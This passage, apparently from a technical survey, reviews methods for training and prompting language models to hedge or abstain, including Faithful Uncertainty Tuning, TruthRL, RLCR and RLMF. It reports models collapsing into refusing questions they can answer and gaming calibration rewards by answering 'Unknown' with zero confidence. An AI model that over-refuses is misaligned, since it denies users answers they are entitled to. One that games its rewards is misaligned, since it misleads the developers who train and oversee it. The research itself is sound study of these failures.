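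Eikema and colleagues trained three open models on 5,654 PopQA questions. The faithfulness of OLMo 2 13B rose from 0.52 to 0.78, whereas asking the original model to hedge raised it only to 0.58. Faithfulness also improved on other trivia-style questions, reaching 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA. Accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. The less compute-intensive version scored 0.73 on PopQA.

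The tuned model's wording followed its confidence to a useful degree. Its score of 0.78 is only slightly above the 0.75 that a constant fifty-fifty hedge would get, but the model used the whole range of phrases. The same mix of phrases used at random would have scored about 0.63, if each phrase is taken to mean the middle of its confidence band.

The phrases at the bottom of the scale are too strong. On PopQA, 34% of the tuned model's responses used "impossible" and another 20% used "almost impossible". Low agreement shows that the model gives many different answers, not that each one is false. If a model names twenty directors equally often, every name gets the label "impossible", even if one of them is right, and a reader who took the word literally would rule out the right one. The phrases are easy to change, however. A different list, with "highly improbable" at the bottom and "definite"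 at the top, scored 0.80.

The judge that measured faithfulness was given examples with the same phrases and the meanings Eikema and colleagues had assigned to them, so the score is valid only if readers share those meanings. The training also made about a tenth of the responses less faithful, with the largest drops on answers that the model was confident about but hedged after training.

Liu and colleagues, who propose a competing method, found smaller gains when they retested Faithful Uncertainty Tuning on ten sets of questions. On their revised measure, Llama 3.1 8B's average faithfulness rose from 0.60 to 0.66 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.54 to 0.67, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 55% to 38%. With only a special prompt, Llama scored 0.67 and Qwen 0.63, so fine-tuning had no clear advantage for Llama.

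They say the simple sentence templates in the training data limit transfer to other tasks and make the hedges repetitive, especially in long responses. In their comparison, people preferred hedges from the competing method at least 95% of the time on naturalness, helpfulness, variety and suitability to the context.

Even on PopQA, the source of its training questions, Qwen3-8B's faithfulness rose only from 0.53 to 0.57, so poor transfer can't explain all of the disappointing result. Tao and colleagues, however, report that fine-tuning on hedges improved both calibration and discrimination in a related 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on several sets of factual questions.

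### Hedging on rare names

Yona and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned model might learn a surface rule, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. This rule would often work, because models are less accurate about obscure people, so good test results can't rule it out. It would fail when the model can correctly answer a question about an obscure person, or can't answer one about a celebrity.

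Mielke and colleagues found that surface features can go far in predicting whether a chatbot's answer is right. A predictor given only the question estimated BlenderBot's chance of being right almost as well as one that also used the answer. A separate language model with no access to BlenderBot's internal activity did about as well. BlenderBot was right less often on "who" and "which" questions, and a predictor could learn this without measuring what information BlenderBot had about the person in question.

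Lin and colleagues tested a similar explanation for GPT-3's confidence in arithmetic. They built a predictor that used only the number of digits, the operation and the way the numbers were written. The predictor did worse than GPT-3's stated confidence on both sets of new questions, so those three features can't fully explain what the model learned.

GPT-3 also did nearly as well without fine-tuning when its prompt contained 50 examples of questions, answers and confidence levels. Lin and colleagues suggest that it already had internal features related to its chance of being right, and that the examples helped it use them. This is evidence against GPT-3 relying on a simple surface rule in arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether models rely on one for facts about people. A direct test would compare equally rare names, some that the model can answer questions about correctly and some that it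 can't.

### Labels that go out of date

The response in each example is based on what the model knew when the developer tested it. Further training can change what the model knows, but the response stays the same. Teaching a model to express doubt requires examples, but the correct examples change as the model does. Yona and colleagues call this the "bootstrapping paradox."

The DuBridge question shows how this can happen. The model got it right in two out of ten attempts. If the penalty for an error is one point (*L* = 1), answering would lose 0.6 points on average, so "I don't know" is the right training response. Suppose the developer then trains the model on scientists' biographies, and it now answers "physics" nine times out of ten. Answering would now gain 0.8 points on average. Reusing the old dataset would teach the model to withhold a fact it has learned.

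With Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the old dataset would contain an even worse response. Each of the two "physics" answers agreed with only one of the other nine answers, so it was labeled "almost impossible". Reusing the dataset would train the model to call a fact it has since learned "almost impossible".

The opposite can also happen. A model may recall a fact when tested, so the developer writes a plain answer, but later training weakens that recall. The example then trains the model to state something it can no longer recall reliably. Repeating the example may restore that fact, but it can also train the model to answer similar questions without enough knowledge.

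Labels can go out of date during fine-tuning. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) examined questions on which Llama 3 8B initially scored below 0.5 for correctness. After the model was fine-tuned on material it knew well, its score improved on 69% of them. The paper identifies this mismatch between fixed labels and changing knowledge as a major cause of over-refusal. But an improvement doesn't always make a label wrong. If the score rises from 0.1 to 0.2, abstaining is still better at *L* = 1.

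Tests can have the same problem. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) sorts its test questions by whether the original model answered them correctly, and counts abstaining as the desired response for the tuned model on those the original missed. By that standard, "I don't know" is still the desired response to the DuBridge question after the model has learned the answer.

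Later training can also weaken a model's tendency to abstain. *SEAT* (2025) found that after ordinary fine-tuning on new facts, a Llama 3 model gave assertive answers to questions on which it had previously abstained. Its internal activity no longer differed between questions about the new facts and questions about things it had never learned. Updating only a small part of the model preserved more of its ability to abstain, but this doesn't correct any labels that have gone out of date.

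### Attempts to keep up with the model

The obvious solution is to test the model again and rewrite the examples, but this takes a lot of computing time. For Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, creating the data for both versions took 15 hours on one high-end chip, compared with about 2.5 hours to fine-tune a model.

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* describes a "rehearsal" meant to anticipate how fine-tuning will change what a model knows. Developers first fine-tune the model on questions it answers correctly and with high certainty, then observe how its knowledge of other questions changes. They can use the results to account for the likely effects of fine-tuning when choosing examples, but the rehearsal can't predict what the model will learn in later training.

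*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) removes the questions whose labels could most easily become wrong after a small change in the model's knowledge, instead of updating those labels. It trains a probe to separate known from unknown questions using the model's internal activity, then keeps only the questions farthest from the dividing line. The disadvantage is that the model gets no examples of borderline questions, where deciding whether to answer is hardest.

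Reinforcement learning can use new answers that the model generates throughout training. *KARL* (2026) estimates what the model can answer correctly from its responses at each stage, so developers don't have to relabel a dataset. Pan and colleagues' method also uses the model's current responses, in this case to set how strongly to encourage abstention.

Pan and colleagues' comparison with R-Tuning only partly supports this approach. R-Tuning was the weakest method on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Qwen3-8B it had the best balance of correct and mistaken abstentions on two sets of questions. The methods differ in other ways besides the age of their labels, and each model was trained only once, so it's unclear from the results how much fresh labels helped.

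*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trains a model on its own current responses, without answer keys or labels that mark questions as answerable. Ten updates on one maths problem with a missing fact did as well as or better than a full pass through 1,125 problems. The model could probably already detect many problems that lack a fact, and the training probably made it more willing to act on that, since one problem can't have taught it which others lack a fact. But a missing fact can be detected from the question itself, whereas nothing in the question about DuBridge shows whether the model knows the answer.

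## Reinforcement learning for hedging and declining

Rewards apply to the responses a model generates during training, so unlike fixed examples, they can reflect changes in which questions it can answer correctly. But a developer who chooses the reward poorly can train the model to refuse every question or to give wrong answers when it could give correct ones.

### Three-way rewards

Right-or-wrong rewards discourage abstention, so *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores abstentions separately from errors. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −1, which corresponds to *L* = 1 and an answering threshold of 0.5.

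They used GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only errors and abstentions, a right-or-wrong reward gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing from the group. With the three-way reward, the abstentions score higher than the errors and become more likely. In a group of correct answers and abstentions, the abstentions score lower and become less likely.

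The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model could read retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 44% | 8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60% | 40% | under 1% |
| Three-way reward | 57% | 19% | 24% |

The three-way reward produced about 4 fewer correct answers and 20 fewer errors per 100 questions than the right-or-wrong reward. That is a good exchange if an error does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

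The model also avoided the severe over-refusal that fine-tuning can cause. On school-level maths problems, which weren't part of the training, it declined 3% and solved 85%, while a version fine-tuned to say "I don't know" wherever the original model had failed declined 91%. Wei and colleagues also tried adding fixed labels to the reward, giving a point for abstaining on questions the original model had never got right. This lowered the net score on CRAG from 37 to 33, probably because the labels didn't change as the model learned.

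A developer can move the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns *r*, answering earns more on average when 2*p* − 1 > *r*, so the threshold is (1 + *r*)/2. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested four values of *r* on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, on about 8,000 questions.

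| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct, wrong, abstained | Qwen: correct, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49%, 51%, 0% | 61%, 39%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46%, 46%, 7% | 60%, 33%, 7% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15%, 6%, 78% | 56%, 27%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10%, 41% |

Granite went from never abstaining to always abstaining. At *r* = 0, it was right on about 71% of the questions it answered. That is above the 65% threshold for *r* = 0.3, so it could have earned slightly more there by continuing to answer those questions. However, the test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

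On open-ended maths problems, Granite had the opposite difficulty. The original model said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of them, so training almost never had an abstention to reward, and the abstention rate stayed at zero. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers, before applying reinforcement learning. Errors fell to 26%, half the original rate, and correct answers fell from 46% to 35%. Reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning had raised correct answers to 66%, with 34% wrong. Compared with that, teaching the model to abstain prevented 8 errors per 100 problems but lost 31 correct answers.

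### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

A model should decline to answer some questions because they leave out necessary information. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a problem that defines *x* but not *y*, then asks for *x*² + *y*. A useful response points out that *y* is missing.

One reward scheme depends on whether the problem is solvable. On a solvable problem, the model earns 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". On an unsolvable one, it earns 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a second model judges that it has correctly explained what is missing. This teaches the model to recognise unsolvable problems, but not to admit that a solvable problem is too hard for it, because even a wrong answer to a solvable problem earns more than abstaining. A model that could solve every solvable problem and explain what is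 missing from every unsolvable one would earn the most by abstaining only when a problem is more than two thirds likely to be unsolvable.

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on 4,600 examples written by a larger model, then applied reinforcement learning on a mix of problems, about 30% of them unsolvable. On their own test, the model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 9% to 68%, and the rate at which it correctly explained what was missing rose from under 1% to 55%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model without this training, abstained on 52% and correctly explained what was missing in 47%.

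Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 49% to 57%, but a version trained without unanswerable questions reached 68%, so learning to abstain reduced the gain by about 10 points. With the penalty for declining solvable problems, the model declined 20% of answerable questions, about the same as before training. Without the penalty, it declined 36%. Some of the gain didn't require training, since five examples in the prompt raised the original model's abstentions to 59% and its correct explanations to 44%.

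### How training can end in refusing everything

Granite's 100% abstention may be a case of a more general problem. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (August 2026), Che, Yuan and colleagues prove that a three-way reward can lead a model to stop answering even when it knows the answer. Developers commonly add a penalty that should pull the model back if it moves too far from the original, but this pull weakens together with the reward signal, so it doesn't prevent the problem.

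To see why, let *a* be the chance that the model answers a question, and let *v* be the log-odds of answering, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). The original model's value is *v*₀, and *β* is the strength of the pull towards it. In the simplest case, training changes *v* in proportion to

*a*(1 − *a*) × [*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *β*(*v* − *v*₀)].

Inside the brackets, *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* is the average points from answering, and *β*(*v* − *v*₀) is the pull back to the original model. The factor *a*(1 − *a*) multiplies both, and it is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. For the same value in the brackets, the reward signal and the pull are both about 2,500 times weaker in the second case.

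This wouldn't matter much if the model could adjust *v* separately for each question. On a question it is likely to get right, the first part of the brackets is positive, so the chance of answering would rise from the start. In a real model, training on one question also affects others. Suppose that *L* = 4.5, which gives a threshold of 0.82, and that the model has a 0.9 chance of being right on half the questions and a 0.2 chance on the rest. Collapse can then happen in four steps:

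1. Answering earns 0.45 points on average on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one. The losses dominate, so training makes the model less likely to answer in general.
2. The chance of answering falls on the easy questions too, because the same internal signal affects both decisions.
3. The model now rarely answers an easy question, so it rarely gets the reward that would teach it to answer more of them. The pull towards the original model has weakened by the same factor.
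4. The average reward rises from well below zero towards zero, since refusing costs nothing. A developer watching only this number would see steady improvement.

Che and colleagues' proof requires three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents the collapse in the models they analyse:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The decisions to answer different questions depend on a shared internal signal with a limited range.
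- Abstaining is one of the actions that the model can choose during training.

The collapse needn't be permanent, but escaping it can take an extremely long time. The standard penalty permits the collapse because of the direction in which it measures the distance between the two models. Measuring in the opposite direction would keep the chance of answering from falling so far, because the penalty's pull wouldn't fade in the same way.

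They tested the prediction on Qwen2.5 1.5B, using short factual questions mixed so that answering everything would lose points. The model's first token had to be a marker for either answering or refusing. On 500 separate questions that the model could answer well, its median chance of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had stopped answering without losing the knowledge. All three runs gave this result.

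Che and colleagues identified the cause with a control experiment. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000. In the collapsed model, they measured a reward signal of zero and a pull of almost zero, compared with a reward signal of 108 in the control at the same step.

A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps, although this model initially answered only about half of the questions it could answer. Its chance of answering stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. At the end, the median chance was back at 1.0 but the mean was 0.65, so the model still rarely answered some questions.

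The researchers built the training mixtures to meet the first condition, tested only one family of models, and haven't tested refusals in the model's own words. But the first condition helps explain the other studies' results. On CRAG with retrieved documents, both of Wei and colleagues' models gave more right answers than wrong ones before training, so answering everything would have gained points at *L* = 1, and neither model collapsed. In Jha and colleagues' tests, the original Granite averaged −0.06 points when it answered every question, and the original Qwen averaged 0.35. Granite abstained on most questions only when the score for abstaining was above −0.06, and no setting gave Qwen more than 0.35 points for abstaining.

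### How normalising rewards changes the threshold

GRPO usually normalises rewards, which means subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Che and colleagues show that this can erase the penalty the developer chose. Take a group of eight responses with seven abstentions and one answer, again with *L* = 4.5:

| The one answer | Reward | Group average | Standard deviation | Normalised reward |
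|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 2.65 |
| Wrong | −4.5 | −0.56 | 1.49 | −2.65 |

A larger penalty also increases the standard deviation, which cancels the penalty's effect. A wrong answer then counts as much as a correct one, as if *L* were 1. Training makes the model more likely to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 0.5, although the developer's penalty should have set the threshold at 0.82.

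The size of the penalty stops mattering only when the model answers so rarely that a group seldom contains more than one answer. When answers are more common, a larger penalty still discourages them. For a question with a *p* of 0.7, these two effects oppose each other, and the model should settle at a chance of answering that depends on group size. The developer could then unintentionally change how often the model abstains by sampling more responses in each group. Che and colleagues confirmed the effect by training a small decision layer on top of an unchanged model. Once answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 all had the same effect.

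Leaving out the division by the standard deviation restores the penalty, but the collapse still happened in tests that did this. Discarding groups made up entirely of abstentions doesn't prevent the collapse either.

Normalisation causes another problem when the reward for abstaining varies with the question. Pan and colleagues wanted to reward abstention more on questions the model usually gets wrong. Suppose a group has one correct answer, three errors and four abstentions. If abstaining earns 0, the normalised reward for the correct answer is 1.89. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.5 raises the group's average, and the correct answer's normalised reward drops to 1.26, so the model learns less from it. In their test, this lowered accuracy by 0.76 percentage points. They instead normalise with abstentions at 0 and adjust the abstentions afterwards. The gains were modest. In a single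 training run, this method produced better abstention than Wei and colleagues' reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions.

### Answering first and deciding later

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and once the model is in use, the developer hides answers whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold. The model can't learn to refuse everything because refusing isn't an option during training. The developer can also change the threshold without retraining.

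The reported confidence is useful only if the reward encourages honesty. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, does this by charging the squared difference between the stated confidence *c* and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, the average charge is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)².

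Only the last term depends on *c*, and it is smallest when *c* = *p*. For example, if the model has a 0.6 chance of being right, its average penalty is 0.24 if it states 0.6, 0.33 if it states 0.9 and 0.40 if it states 1.0.

The Brier score alone is a bad reward, however. An honest model with *p* = 0.6 loses 0.24 points, while one that gives an absurd answer and states a confidence of zero loses nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a point for each correct answer, in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). With honest confidence, the average reward is

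*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

This rises with *p*, so the model always gains by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The same reward is equivalent to a series of three-way rewards, which follows from a result in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In this series, the model would get the same question at every possible answering threshold *t*, with a matching penalty for wrong answers, and would answer only when *t* is below its stated confidence *c*. If the score at each threshold has a weight of 2(1 − *t*), a correct answer earns 2*c* − *c*² in total and a wrong one earns −*c*², which are exactly the RLCR rewards. The model therefore learns to state a confidence that works at any threshold, whereas an ordinary three-way reward trains it for only one threshold.

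Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained version of Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples so that the model would have reason to doubt its answers. They compared RLCR with training that rewarded only correctness, and with a classifier trained to predict which of the correctness-trained model's answers were right.

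| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness, plus a classifier | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The figures for correctness-only training match those of a model that claims to be 100% sure of every answer. RLCR corrected this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy, and some of the improvement transferred to six other sets of questions. The RLCR model was still overconfident on those unfamiliar questions, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. With an AUROC of 0.68 or 0.69, a developer who hid the low-confidence answers would also hide many correct ones.

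The RLCR model writes a short analysis of its doubts before stating its confidence. Without this analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09. Asking the model trained for correctness to write a similar analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Che and colleagues recommend giving more weight to correctness than RLCR does. RLCR's average reward, *p*², rises slowly when *p* is near zero, so improving on the hardest questions adds little reward. Giving two points for a correct answer makes the average *p* + *p*², which doesn't flatten near zero. With this reward, their 1.5-billion-parameter model became more accurate and better calibrated, and the share of questions above the answering threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% of questions above the threshold and an accuracy of 94%. They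 used a probe to read the confidence from the models' internal activity, so their tests don't show whether the models could write it as text, as Damani and colleagues' model did.

### When wrong answers pay

In a comparison of reward functions published in July 2026, Tan and colleagues tested what happens when the balance between correctness and calibration is wrong. With the Brier score as the only reward, Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions. Models trained with such rewards sometimes responded "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which counts as a wrong answer with perfect calibration.

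A subtler mistake is to keep the point for correctness but double the weight of the Brier score. An honest model's average reward is then *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is negative when *p* is below 0.5. At *p* = 0.3, for example, trying to answer loses 0.12 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence loses nothing. A model trained on this reward should therefore give up on hard questions but still answer easy ones.

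Qwen2.5 3B did roughly this on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. Compared with the RLCR reward, the doubled weight lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions, from 42% to 23% on medium ones and from 20% to 10% on hard ones. It made almost no difference on one set of maths problems but lowered accuracy to nearly zero on another. A developer could therefore test a faulty reward on the wrong questions and see no problem.

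Another common scoring rule, the log loss, is riskier because its penalty has no upper limit. When a correct answer earns one point and the log loss has a weight of 1, a model scores higher on average by giving up whenever *p* is below about 0.65. Developers can avoid this problem by limiting how close the stated confidence can get to 0 or 1 and reducing the weight.

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that encourage honest confidence but punish overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. The resulting models mostly erred in the expected direction, so a developer who considers overconfidence more dangerous can choose a reward that punishes it more. But a reward that encourages correct answers in theory may still be hard to learn from. On easy problems from one maths set, the reward that most discouraged overconfidence produced 33% accuracy, compared with 53% for a reward based only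 on correctness.

### Rewards based on a listener

Two methods from 2024 based the reward on how somebody would interpret the response. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, used one model as a speaker and another as a listener. The speaker answered trivia questions, and the listener saw each response with the answer itself blanked out, so it had to decide from the wording whether to accept it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ranked the outcomes:

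1. The listener accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one.
2. The listener rejects a correct answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

They turned these rankings into about 14,000 pairs of better and worse responses and trained the speaker directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. In a test on 100 questions, people accepted the trained model's wrong answers 47% less often and didn't reject significantly more of its correct ones. The model hedged more when it was likely to be wrong, and sometimes abstained, although the researchers hadn't given it examples of abstention. When it was right, it used more detail and a more authoritative tone. This could be a weakness, because the training checked only the final answer, not whether the added details were true.

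In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to whole paragraphs by Llama 2 7B. They first sampled many paragraphs on the same topic, had another model summarise them with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and fine-tuned Llama on the summaries. In the second stage, a simulated reader used one of Llama's paragraphs to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward was the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which is −0.22 for a probability of 80% and −1.61 for 20%.

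Like the log loss, this reward has no lower limit, but a model gains nothing from deliberate errors, because a paragraph with an absurd claim and a warning not to believe it wouldn't help the reader find the right answer. The trained model was about as accurate as versions fine-tuned for factual accuracy but better calibrated, and the improvement carried over to scientific questions and biographies. The method can also handle several claims in the same text, which RLCR's single confidence score can't.

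### RLMF

The methods above train a model's expressed confidence to match whether its answers are right. Liu and colleagues, who also proposed the revised faithfulness measure, train expressed confidence to match the model's intrinsic confidence. They call their method "reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback" (RLMF), where metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking.

Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tune the model to put a confidence score after each sentence. The model then generates several responses to each training question, and the agreement among them gives an estimate of its intrinsic confidence in each sentence. The reward combines faithfulness with correctness, calibration against the right answers, and use of the required format.

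The new part is a self-judgement. After each response, the model has to predict how faithful its own scores are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues compare this prediction with the share of sentences whose scores really are close to the intrinsic confidence:

*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

If a response has four sentences and three of the scores are close, the actual share of close scores is 0.75. A prediction of 0.5 gives *Z* = 0.94, and a prediction of 0 gives *Z* = 0.44. For responses with above-average faithfulness, training multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 + *Z*, which is 1.94 for the first prediction and 1.44 for the second. Responses with below-average faithfulness get no such boost, so a model can't get one by producing unfaithful scores and correctly predicting that they are unfaithful.

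The researchers also use the model's self-judgement to choose the training questions. The model rates how well its wording matches its confidence on many questions, and they keep the 1,000 highest-rated and the 1,000 lowest-rated.

A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, turns the scores into hedges in a separate step. It receives the response, a few suitable hedges for each sentence's score, and details such as the audience and style, then rewrites the response so that the hedges fit naturally. Liu and colleagues keep this step out of the training because reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat the same few phrases, and the faithfulness measure doesn't penalise repetition. A developer can also change the hedges for a different audience without retraining the model.

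The models were trained on PopQA and tested on ten question sets. The table gives average faithfulness on the revised measure, accuracy, and the Brier score (lower is better) of the models' intrinsic confidence. "Plain reinforcement learning" leaves out the boost for accurate self-judgement.

| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
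| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| RLMF, scores | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| RLMF, hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| RLMF, scores | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| RLMF, hedges | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Converting scores to hedges lost almost nothing. Constant wording alone can't explain the average, because on PopQA the models' stated confidence rose and fell with their intrinsic confidence across the whole scale. Training on three other sets of questions gave averages of 0.80 or 0.81, so the method doesn't depend on PopQA.

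It is less certain how much of the gain comes from self-judgement. Self-judgement raised Llama's faithfulness by only 0.07 over plain reinforcement learning. The difference was much larger for Qwen because plain reinforcement learning worked on PopQA (0.75) but transferred badly to other questions, scoring only 0.20 on one set. With randomly chosen training questions, Qwen still scored 0.76, but its accuracy fell to 23%. Training seems sensitive to such choices, and the published results use the best settings for each experiment, so another developer might see smaller gains.

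Scores that match a model's intrinsic confidence more faithfully aren't always better at predicting whether its answers are correct. Llama's Brier score, for example, was worse with RLMF than with plain reinforcement learning. The trained models also had at most 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 69% and 78% of the questions correctly. The trained Qwen model hedged more faithfully than either of them but gave more wrong answers.

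## Control by instruction and by rewriting

Most companies that deploy a chatbot can't retrain the model behind it. They can tell the model how to express doubt, or edit its answers before users see them. The companies that build the models also publish rules for how the models should behave.

### Developers' written rules

The Model Spec is OpenAI's set of rules for its models. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company wants its models to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on the February 2025 version, lists the rule "Express uncertainty" as a guideline. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), guidelines are defaults that users and developers can override. A company could therefore ask for answers without hedges, and the chatbot should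 normally comply unless a stronger rule forbids it.

The December 2025 version ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking fits almost any threshold for answering. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points, then any *L* above zero gives this ranking. At *L* = 0.1, a model should answer when it is more than 9% likely to be right, and at *L* = 9 only when it is more than 90% likely. Two models could therefore both follow the ranking and still differ in whether they answer most doubtful questions.

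Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is closer to a rule about faithfulness. Under it, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. The constitution also treats needless caveats as a form of over-caution. But it doesn't specify how to measure Claude's confidence, and estimates of a model's confidence can differ widely.

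A published rule also isn't evidence of how a model behaves. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Spec a "north star" and presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it.

### Telling a model the penalty for errors

A developer can supply the numbers a ranking lacks by putting them in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues tried this with four leading models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In one condition, the models saw only the question. In the others, the prompt also stated how much credit an abstention earned, which is equivalent to stating a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for an error.

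They also tested a simple consistency check. The model answers twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. The table shows the average score per question with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Check only | Check and stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
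| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty raised every model's score, and the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below the zero that a model would get by declining every question. These negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9, although the prompts had told the models to answer only above those thresholds.

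A model could miss the threshold because it ignores the instruction, or because it follows the instruction but greatly overestimates its chance of being right. The scores can't separate these explanations, but they do show that at least some models had useful information they weren't acting on. For GPT-5, the consistency check without a stated penalty helped more than the stated penalty without the check. The scores imply that the check cut GPT-5's errors from 44% of questions to 14%, while correct answers fell only from 49% to 42%. GPT-5's answers often disagreed with each other on questions it was getting wrong, but stating the penalty didn't make it use this disagreement as well as an external check did.

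Instructions worked better at reducing refusals. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty, its refusals fell from 63.2% of questions to 1.5%. Correct answers rose by about 6 percentage points and wrong ones by 56. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so most of its earlier refusals had been sensible. Permission to guess also raised Claude Opus 4.5's share of correct answers, from 37% to 46%. It seems easier to stop a model from abstaining than to make it abstain at a particular rate.

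Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. Someone who asks about a drug dose, for example, expects the chatbot to work out that a mistake would be serious.

### MetaFaith

Instructions can ask models to hedge instead of abstaining. In the 2024 tests, asking models to hedge when unsure improved faithfulness only modestly. *MetaFaith* extended those tests to 19 models and 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, covering obscure facts, science, mathematics and common sense. It used the same basic measure of faithfulness, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, and estimated each model's confidence from twenty extra answers per question.

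The *MetaFaith* preprint first checked the judge by comparing decisiveness scores for 300 hedged answers with people's ratings of the same hedges. Scores from the preprint's prompt had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings, compared with only 0.21 for the original 2024 scoring method, which is one more reason to be careful with the 2024 scores.

They then tried four short instructions that asked for uncertainty in slightly different ways. The table compares the average score without such an instruction to the average with the best of the four for each dataset.

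| Model | No instruction | Best short instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The right-hand column slightly overstates how well the instructions work, because the researchers picked the best ones after seeing the results. A developer who has to choose one instruction in advance should expect worse results. The exact wording mattered little on average, but different models did best with different versions.

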